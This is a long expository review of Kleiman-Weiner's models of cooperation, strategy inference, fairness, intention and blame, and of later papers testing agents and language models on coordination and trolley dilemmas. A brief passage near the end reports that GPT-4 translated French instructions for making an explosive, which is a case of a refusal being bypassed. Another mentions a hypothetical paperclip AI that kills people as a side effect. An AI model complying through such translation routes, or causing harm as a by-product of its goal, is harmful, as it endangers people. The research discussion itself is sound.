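Kleiman-Weiner presents the group agent as the first formal version of an influential psychological account of how people collaborate. Some philosophers require more for a joint intention, and at the end of the chapter he quotes a definition by one of them, Michael Bratman. Under this definition, you and I jointly intend to paint a house only if each of us intends that we paint it. Each of us must also intend that we paint it because of both those intentions and through individual plans that mesh.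 All of this must be common knowledge between us.

Of the conditions in Bratman's definition, the group agent best meets the one requiring meshing plans, since both players' parts come from a single plan. It partly meets the "because" condition, since a player cooperates when it infers that the other is cooperating. Common knowledge is harder to establish, because each player assumes that the other is imagining the same planner, but nothing guarantees this, and the two may begin with different ideas of whose points matter more. Kleiman-Weiner does not claim that the model meets Bratman's definition, but he hopes that later work will show how it captures some aspects of that definition.

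### Strategies as small machines

An observer in chapter 4 can explain behavior only as cooperating or competing. But a person might forgive one betrayal but not a second, or punish for two rounds and then relent. In chapter 5, Kleiman-Weiner returns to the repeated prisoner's dilemma and tries to infer strategies without listing them in advance.

He represents a strategy as a state machine. The machine is always in one of a few states, each state sets the player's move, and the partner's move determines which state comes next. Tit-for-Tat has two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Semi-Grim has the same two, but its next state is partly random. If one player cooperates and the other defects, it goes to the cooperating state 40% of the time.

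Researchers usually draw up a shortlist of strategies and estimate how common each one is. The economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette did this in 2011 and attributed more than 80% of play in their experiment to Tit-for-Tat and Always-Defect. This method can only find strategies on the shortlist. Yves Breitmoser later showed that Semi-Grim, which wasn't on theirs, explained their data better.

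Kleiman-Weiner's alternative is a prior over machines of any size, built with a statistical tool known as a hierarchical Dirichlet process. The method repeatedly guesses which state the player was in on each round, and favours states and transitions that it has already used. For an existing state k, and for a given move by the partner, the rule is roughly:

chance of going from state j to state k = (times it has gone from j to k + c × popularity of k) ÷ (times it has left j + c)

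In the chapter, the constant c is 0.5. Suppose the machine has moved from state j three times after a defection, each time to state k, and k's overall popularity is 0.5. The chance that it goes to k again is 3.25 ÷ 3.5, or 93%. The other 7% is spread over all other states, including ones it has never used. The method therefore favors small machines but can add states when they are needed to explain the record.

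Kleiman-Weiner tested the inference method on simulated players whose strategies he knew, with 200 runs for each of four strategies and records of 5 to 200 rounds. It identified Tit-for-Tat and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift from less data than the more complicated strategies needed. Even when it inferred the wrong machine, it often predicted the next move correctly. When he corrupted a fifth of the observations, it needed more data and tended to add extra states to account for the errors.

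He then reanalysed data from 41 pairs who had played at least ten rounds in Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment. When mutual cooperation paid little more than mutual defection, the inferred strategy was mostly Always-Defect. When it paid much more, Always-Cooperate was the most common result. Tit-for-Tat was rare.

These people might still have acted differently if their partners had. If both players cooperate in every round, Tit-for-Tat and Always-Cooperate produce identical records, and the prior favors Always-Cooperate because it has one state rather than two. Only a defection could distinguish them. Many pairs cooperated throughout or defected throughout, and only a few played more than 20 rounds. The simulated players were easier to identify because their opponents moved at random, which soon reveals how a strategy responds in every situation.

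In one 23-round game with a complicated pattern, the method favoured machines with three or more states for both players. Kleiman-Weiner takes this as a sign that people's real strategies are more complex than the standard ones. But he picked this pair of players because their play looked complex, and his simulations show that mistakes can produce extra states. A player who changes strategy partway through can also produce them, because the method assumes that each player keeps one strategy for the whole game.

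The prior also doesn't depend on a strategy's payoff. If someone has cooperated in every round so far, most of us would suspect they have some way of dealing with cheats, because Always-Cooperate is easy to exploit. Kleiman-Weiner suggests building this kind of suspicion into the prior.

### Dividing the work in a kitchen

Kleiman-Weiner later co-authored three papers that study these problems using AI agents. The closest to chapter 4 is *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020), in which agents prepare food in small grid kitchens modelled on the video game Overcooked. The agents have to decide who will chop, plate and deliver, but they can't communicate.

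Each agent keeps a probability for every way of assigning the current tasks, including both agents working on the same one. It updates these probabilities by inverse planning from the moves everyone has seen, and acts on the most likely assignment. If that assignment has two agents sharing a task, each imagines a central planner that controls both, an idea that Wang and colleagues credit to the paper behind chapter 4. If the agents have separate tasks, each predicts the other's route and plans around it. Because the agents all want the same thing, they no longer need to infer whether a partner is cooperating or competing, only what the partner is doing.

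The tests covered three recipes in three kitchens, with 20 runs of each combination. These are the average numbers of steps to finish a dish:

| Agent | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Full method** | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| **Same initial guess, no updating** | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| **Updating, but all assignments equally likely at first** | 50.4 | 56.8 |
| **Never shares a task** | 71.6 | 67.2 |
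| **Ignores what others are doing** | 71.1 | 75.9 |

With two agents, a good initial guess, which favours assignments that the agents can finish quickly, saves about 15 steps. Updating that guess by watching the partner saves only about two steps, but with three agents updating saves about seven. When Wang and colleagues paired agents of different types, the full method averaged 48.3 steps and the version without a good initial guess averaged 48.8, a difference smaller than the margin of error.

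They also asked 45 people to watch six scenes and judge who was doing what. The full method matched these judgements better than any of the alternatives. Unlike most human cooks, an agent that has passed its partner a tomato to chop can't tell that its own part is finished, so it doesn't look ahead to the next job.

### Practice in place of inference

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) cites the chapter 4 paper for its account of how people cooperate. The researchers train a neural network by trial and error, with a copy of itself as the partner, and don't build the chapter 4 paper's inference into their agents.

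This method normally works badly for cooperation, for the same reason that players in chapter 4 can clash over which way to circle. An agent and its copy settle on a convention such as "I go up, you go down", and the agent fails with a partner who has learned the opposite. The usual remedy is to train with many partners. Jha and colleagues instead kept one partner and varied the surroundings, using a program that can generate up to 1.16 × 10^17 kitchens, and no fixed convention works in all of them.

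In a simple test where two agents must go to different squares, their agent scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on a layout it had never seen, while a perfect player would have scored 0.955. They then ran tests in 100 new kitchens, where two rival methods, each trained in a single kitchen to cope with varied or unpredictable partners, scored zero every time.

Eighty people also played with the agents, in two kitchens that the rivals had trained in and the new agent had never seen. The new agent scored higher than the rival trained with many partners but lower than E3T, the best existing method for a single kitchen. People nevertheless preferred it to E3T. They found it less frustrating and more adaptable, and it bumped into them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that it had learned a general habit of keeping out of the way, which sometimes lowers the score.

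One of the thesis's objections to trial-and-error learning is that it needs long practice at each new task. This agent needed three billion steps of practice, but only once, and could then work in kitchens it had never seen. It shows that a machine can cooperate with strangers without an explicit model of their intentions, though that doesn't make it a good theory of how people learn, since no child gets that much practice. Nobody can look up the agent's beliefs about its partner, whereas the model in *Too many cooks* represents such beliefs as probabilities, which are easy to read.

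### Predicting people with scripts

The third paper still uses Bayes' rule but doesn't model beliefs and goals. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much everyday behaviour follows scripts. You can predict that someone at a crossing will wait for the green light without knowing where they are going. The paper's system, ROTE, gives a language model a record of an agent's actions so far and uses it to generate about 30 short Python programs that might explain them. ROTE then applies Bayes' rule to give more weight to programs that fit the record, and uses the weighted programs to predict the agent's next move.

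This closely resembles chapter 5. The programs are mostly small state machines, the method favours short ones, and nobody has to list the possible strategies in advance. But Jha and colleagues don't cite the chapter 5 paper, so the resemblance isn't evidence that their method came from it. They cite the chapter 4 paper as an example of inverse planning, which they consider too slow for complicated settings.

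They compared ROTE with a language model that predicts moves directly, and with AutoToM, which uses a language model to propose beliefs and goals and then applies inverse planning. The table gives the accuracy of the best version of each:

| Behaviour to predict | ROTE | Language model alone | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scripted agents on a grid, about ten moves ahead** | 52% | 34% | 20% |
| **People on the same grid, about ten moves ahead** | 33% | 18% | 16% |
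| **AI agents doing household chores, next action** | 54% | 33% | 5% |

The grid has six possible actions, so random guessing would be right about 17% of the time, and neither of the other methods did better than that when predicting people. The comparison used only small language models, with at most 16 billion parameters, and AutoToM scored zero with two of the three. Its results may reflect the limits of those models more than those of inverse planning.

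The human test also favoured scripts, because the researchers asked the ten players to act out ten set routines, such as patrolling the edge of the grid. Another 25 people tried to predict what these players would do next, and overall they did about as well as ROTE. ROTE was better at predicting some repetitive routines, such as going up when possible and otherwise down, but people were much better when the player had a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

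A program can work in a new place if it describes the behaviour in the right terms. "Follow the wall anticlockwise" works on any grid. ROTE's programs predicted scripted agents on new grids better than the alternatives, though less accurately than on the original grids. But a program that only repeats where Mira went for lunch will fail when the noodle stall moves. Jha and colleagues found a similar limit in the household tests, where forcing the programs to be strict state machines made predictions worse. They suggest that inverse planning may suit such cases better.

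## People judging hypothetical cases: fairness, intention and moral permissibility

The experiments in chapters 6 and 7 use short stories about office bonuses and runaway trolleys instead of games played for points. Kleiman-Weiner asks people what they would do or what they think of someone who acted. He models both kinds of answer with inverse planning and represents each decision as an influence diagram, a graph that links an agent's choices to the events they cause and to the utilities that depend on those events.

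### Wasting money to look impartial

In a hypothetical case in chapter 6, Max has to set the bonuses of two colleagues, Alex and Josh, who do the same job equally well. He can give one of them $1,000 and the other $100, or give both the same amount. In the starkest version, the equal amount is $0, so choosing it leaves both colleagues worse off and helps nobody.

Kleiman-Weiner explains why people might still choose it with a model in three layers. The first is a decision maker who cares about efficiency (how much money the colleagues get) and equity (whether it matches what they deserve):

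utility = the sum, over colleagues, of (welfare weight × bonus) − (dislike of inequity × amount of inequity)

For two equally deserving people, the amount of inequity is the difference between their bonuses.

The second layer is a judge who sees one decision and infers whether Max has a favourite. The judge initially treats impartiality and favouritism as equally likely. An impartial Max gives both colleagues a welfare weight of 1, while a partial Max gives his favourite 6 and the other −6.

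The third layer is a decision maker who anticipates this judge:

utility = the first layer's utility − 1,350 × the judge's belief that he is partial

The figure of 1,350 comes from fitting the model to people's answers. An impartial Max counts each dollar of bonus as 1, so being certain to look partial is as bad for him as $1,350 of lost bonuses, which is more than the $1,100 at stake.

A new calculation from these equations, with the dislike of inequity set to 1, shows the effect. Unequal bonuses are worth 1,100 − 900 = 200 to an impartial Max, and giving nothing is worth 0. If he doesn't care how he looks, he gives nothing 22% of the time. But a judge who sees Alex get the $1,000 becomes 56% sure that Max has a favourite. Once Max takes this into account, unequal bonuses are worth about −557, and he gives nothing 73% of the time.

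In the first experiment, 89 people said what they would do in Max's place, and another 104 read what Max did and said which colleague he liked better. Almost half of the first group chose to give neither colleague a bonus when the alternative was unequal bonuses. More than three quarters chose the equal amount when it was $100, giving up $900. The second group saw strong favouritism in the unequal bonuses, even when the only alternative was to waste all the money.

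The second experiment (54 people choosing, 158 judging) added the option of flipping a coin for the $1,000. Someone who wants Alex to win and Josh to lose would not leave it to chance, so in the model a coin flip is good evidence of impartiality. When the equal bonus was $100 or less, people now flipped the coin instead of wasting the money, and the judges did not consider this partial. This is the chapter's best evidence, because the coin flip produces the same unequal bonuses as before, and a dislike of unequal results can't explain why people now accepted them.

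Kleiman-Weiner fitted the model to half the data and tested it on the other half, where it had an R² of 0.93 across choices and judgements (1 would be a perfect fit). On choices alone, the full model reached 0.96, compared with 0.74 for a version without the concern about looking partial.

People's choices fit the theory less well when Alex had the better work evaluation. Over 70% then gave Alex $1,000 and Josh $100, even when they could have given both $1,000 or more. This cost Josh at least $900 and gained Alex nothing. They can't have been trying to look impartial, because the judges found the equal bonus less partial even here. Only the equity term in the model can explain the choice. If Alex's merit is 4 and Josh's is 1, the unequal bonuses have an inequity of 600, compared with 3,000 for $1,000 each.

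All these bonuses were imaginary, which made them easier to throw away than real money. Kleiman-Weiner also leaves open whether people want to look impartial to others or to themselves. He expects people who are fair only for the sake of their image to stop being fair when nobody can see them, but neither experiment varied whether anyone would find out.

### Separating an aim from a side effect

Chapter 7 is about what an action was for. It starts from the doctrine of double effect, a rule in moral philosophy for acts that have both good and bad results. Under this rule, an act is permissible if it meets four conditions:

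1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The agent intends the good results and not the bad ones.
3. There is no way to get the good results without the bad ones.
4. The bad results are not out of proportion to the good.

The second condition requires a way to tell what someone intended. Kleiman-Weiner first finds the plan that gives the agent the highest expected utility, and notes what the agent expects to happen if the plan goes well. He then imagines that one of those results would happen whatever the agent did. If the agent would now choose a different plan, that result was a reason for the original plan, so the agent intended it; otherwise it was a side effect. Sometimes the plan would change only if several results were guaranteed together, and he then counts the smallest such set as intended.

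In the side-track trolley problem, for example, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and Hank can throw a switch that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. Suppose Hank values each life at 1 and the effort of throwing the switch at −0.05. He would still throw the switch if the man were going to die anyway, but not if the five were already safe. So he intends to save the five, and the man's death is a side effect.

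In the loop-track case, the side track rejoins the main line, and the trolley will still kill the five unless it hits the man and stops. If the trolley were going to hit him whatever Hank did, Hank would have no reason to throw the switch, so he intends to hit the man. But he would throw it even if the man were going to survive the collision, so he doesn't intend the man's death. Earlier research found that people consider this case less permissible than the case without the loop, although the number of deaths is the same. The intention to hit the man may explain why.

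### From intentions to degrees of permissibility

The doctrine gives a yes-or-no answer, but people's moral judgements come in degrees. Kleiman-Weiner suggests in the précis that this is partly because people are uncertain about what the agent had in mind. An observer in the model has to infer Hank's desires, values and intentions together from one action, and initially thinks Hank is unlikely to want anyone dead.

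The chapter combines these inferences with the harm done in three linked equations, which simplify to one:

permissibility = chance that he meant to help × chance that he did not mean harm ÷ (1 + shortfall)

The shortfall is how much worse the action was than the best one available, measured roughly in lives. It applies only to actions that cause harm. Suppose an observer is 90% sure that Hank meant to help and 95% sure that he meant no harm. The permissibility is 0.86 if he chose the best action available, but falls to 0.43 if he could have saved one more life.

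Kleiman-Weiner tested the model in three online studies:

| Study | People | Scenarios | Correlation with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hank's brother or one to five strangers on the tracks** | 202 | 22 | 0.97 |
| **A second switch that may not work** | 198 | 16 | 0.96 |
| **Lives and valuable company equipment** | 245 | 30, ten of them repeated from the first study | 0.93 |

In the first study, people found it less permissible for Hank to kill his brother than to kill a stranger, and saving his brother became less permissible as more strangers died as a result. They also inferred that Hank put loved ones first if he saved his brother and valued all lives equally if he killed him. Doing nothing was always more acceptable than throwing the switch.

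The second study tests whether people look ahead to the rest of a plan. A trolley is heading towards one man on the main track. Hank can throw a switch to divert it to a side track with two or five people on it, and a second switch can then send it on to an empty track. The chance that the second switch is broken is 0%, 40%, 90% or 100%. With five people on the side track and a 40% chance of failure, diverting the trolley leads to two expected deaths instead of one certain death. People who read that Hank threw the first switch inferred that he liked taking risks. People judged him harshly when he did nothing even though the second switch was sure to work. In the model, caution can't explain his inaction in that case, so the remaining explanation is that he wanted the man to die.

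In the third study, Hank owned the train company, and equipment worth over $20 million was on one of the tracks. When he diverted the trolley onto five people, sparing one man and the equipment, participants inferred that he wanted to save the equipment. They didn't think he was trying to save the man or kill the five. The equipment made his actions seem slightly less permissible.

Across all three studies, the model's predictions correlated with 288 average answers at 0.95. The correlation is this high partly because it pools different questions, and people nearly always thought Hank was more likely to be saving someone than killing someone. A better test is the comparison with a statistical model based on surface cues, such as how many people were on each track. That model had 96 fitted parameters and reached a correlation of only 0.71 on held-out data, while Kleiman-Weiner's had four and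 reached 0.94.

Kleiman-Weiner reports that the fit was weakest in the equipment study, but he doesn't analyse individual errors. He does describe a kind of case the model would probably get wrong. If someone has seconds to choose among many tracks and picks one slightly worse than the best, people may forgive the mistake, but the formula still counts the shortfall.

Another difficulty is the Knobe effect, people's tendency to call a side effect intentional more readily when it is bad. In the human comparison in *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the average rating of intentionality was 7.62 for bad side effects and 4.47 for good ones. Kleiman-Weiner's model uses intention to explain moral judgement, but the Knobe effect suggests that moral judgement also influences whether people see an act as intentional. His wording may have avoided some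 of this, because he asked whether Hank acted "in order to" kill, a narrower question than whether Hank killed intentionally.

### The right act for the wrong reason

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon objects to giving intentions so much weight in deciding what is permissible. He imagines a politician who saves a rival's mother only so that the rival won't inherit her money and spend it on the campaign. The motive is ugly, but Scanlon thinks the rescue is still permissible.

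Kleiman-Weiner raises this objection and designs the equipment study around it, but doesn't settle it. He finds that people assume a good motive unless they have evidence of a bad one. This explains how they interpret an ambiguous rescue, but leaves open whether a rescue with a known bad motive is wrong.

Under his formula, the politician counts as intending to help, because he intends the mother to live as a means of keeping the money from his rival. This result matches Scanlon's view. But an owner who diverts the trolley only to protect his equipment, and happens to save five people, does not intend to help anyone. The formula therefore gives his action a permissibility of zero however many people he saves, a result Scanlon rejects.

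Studies of hypothetical cases can show which features of a case change people's judgements, and by how much, but not whether those judgements are correct or what the same people would do if they faced a real runaway trolley.

### Blame and intention in machines

At the end of chapter 7, Kleiman-Weiner argues that a machine with harmless desires could still form terrible intentions. His example is Nick Bostrom's imagined superintelligence, which destroys the world to make paperclips. He suggests that if people could audit a machine's intentions, they could hold it to moral constraints such as the doctrine of double effect. But a machine that killed people purely as a by-product of making paperclips would not intend their deaths, so only the doctrine's other conditions would rule out the killing.

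Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, restate the theory with AI agents in mind, using causal models instead of influence diagrams. They also define a degree of blameworthiness. For a bad outcome, and compared with one alternative action, it is:

blame = (chance of the outcome given what the agent did − its chance under the alternative) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) ÷ N

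If the alternative would have made the outcome more likely, the first bracketed term is zero. N sets how much cost counts as an excuse, and the overall blame is the highest value across the alternatives.

In one case, six people die if the agent leaves a lever alone. If the agent pulls it, five still die, but the sixth has only a 0.2 chance of dying. An agent who does nothing gets no blame for the five deaths and a blame of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for the sixth. If pulling the lever had an extra cost of 2, and N were 10, the blame for the sixth death would fall to 0.8 × (10 − 2) ÷ 10 = 0.64.

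The probabilities need not be the agent's own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge a doctor who didn't read a drug's warnings by what the doctor should have known. The definition works less well for groups. If every fisherman rightly expects the others to overfish, each bears little blame for the collapse of the fish stock, though the fleet as a whole bears nearly all of it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide the fleet's blame among the fishermen.

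Blame in this sense ignores the agent's aims. Someone who diverts the trolley from five people to one gets the maximum blame score of 1 for that person's death. They therefore define intention separately, and their definition gives the same answers as the thesis for the side track and the loop. They warn, however, that the answer for the loop depends on how the modeller draws the diagram. If it treats hitting the man and killing him as a single event, the agent does intend his death.

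Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found two faults in the 2018 definition. An agent can count as intending something it can't influence, and can fail to count as intending the thing it acted for. Their example is an algorithm that picks videos to keep a user watching. Its best possible result is that the user falls asleep with the app running, which it can't bring about. The 2018 definition implies that the algorithm intends the user to watch in that case and no other.

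Their repaired definition requires that the agent believe its action can affect the outcome. They also turn it into a behavioural test that doesn't require looking inside the machine. The tester makes an outcome certain and sees whether the agent changes what it does. They apply this test to earlier experiments with agents trained on a video game in which the player collects a coin. In training, one agent had always found the coin at the end of the level. When researchers put the coin right in front of it, it still ran to the end, so it had never intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course.

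The test is less reliable for language models. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. A naive use of the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. More likely, the added sentence changed how the request looked as well as what the user knew.

### Language models and the trolley

Kleiman-Weiner has since tested language models on trolley problems. In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) built on the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected about 40 million human judgements on whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. They wrote 460 such dilemmas and translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate. Presenting the two options in both orders gave 98,440 prompts, which they used to test 19 models.

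For each model, they measured how often it spared humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of high status over people of low status. The misalignment score is the distance between these six proportions and the human ones:

misalignment = the square root of the sum, over the six dimensions, of (model's proportion − human proportion)²

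The score runs from 0 to about 2.45. Only three models, all from Meta's Llama 3 family, scored below 0.6, the equivalent of being off by about 25 percentage points on every dimension. GPT-4o Mini did worst, mainly because it nearly always gave the same answer on a given dimension. If 80% of people would spare the young, a model that always does so is off by 0.2 on that dimension, even though it sides with the majority every time. The score measures how well a model reproduces the split in human opinion, which is different from making good choices.

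The models' answers varied by language, but for most models, alignment was no worse in languages with fewer speakers. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.58 in English, 0.38 in Chinese and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. When Jin and colleagues reworded the questions in five ways for two models, at least four of the five versions got the same answer 76% of the time. The comparison with human opinion is rough because the human data are grouped by country and the models' answers by language.

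The only choice in these dilemmas is whom to spare, so they don't test the main idea of chapter 7, that people judge an act by the intention behind it. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) examines the reasons models give in 640 similar dilemmas. Reasoning produced before a choice appealed more to duties and rules, while explanations produced afterwards appealed more to consequences, so an explanation given afterwards is a poor guide to how a model would have reasoned beforehand. None of the 16 kinds of reason in the study concerns anyone's intentions.

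Language models share people's leniency towards doing nothing. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, described each of 218 dilemmas in two ways, so that inaction led to opposite results. In one version of a dilemma about an injured deer, a friend will put the deer down only if you ask, and in the other the friend will do it unless you object. A model that recommends doing nothing both times prefers inaction itself. The eight models tested did this in 6% to 55% of cases, and larger models did it less often than smaller ones in the same family. Lee and colleagues chose dilemmas likely to bring out the bias, so these rates are higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas.

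The closest test of chapter 7's central link is Wu and Dreher's (2026) *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*. They gave five models a story about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it, then compared the models' ratings with those of two groups of people. Models and people largely agreed on when the doctor's character was better. But in the main comparison, people didn't see the doctor as caring more about helping others after reporting the fraud, and they suspected more hostility. Every model rated the doctor as caring more about helping others after reporting, by 0.65 to 3.52 points on a six-point scale, and the models' hostility ratings didn't consistently rise.

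In Kleiman-Weiner's theory, moral judgements generalise to new cases through the inferred motive. A model that matches people's verdicts but attributes different motives could therefore disagree with them in cases where motive matters more. Wu and Dreher did not test this, and because they collected the ratings of motive and character together, their results don't show that either people or models infer one from the other.
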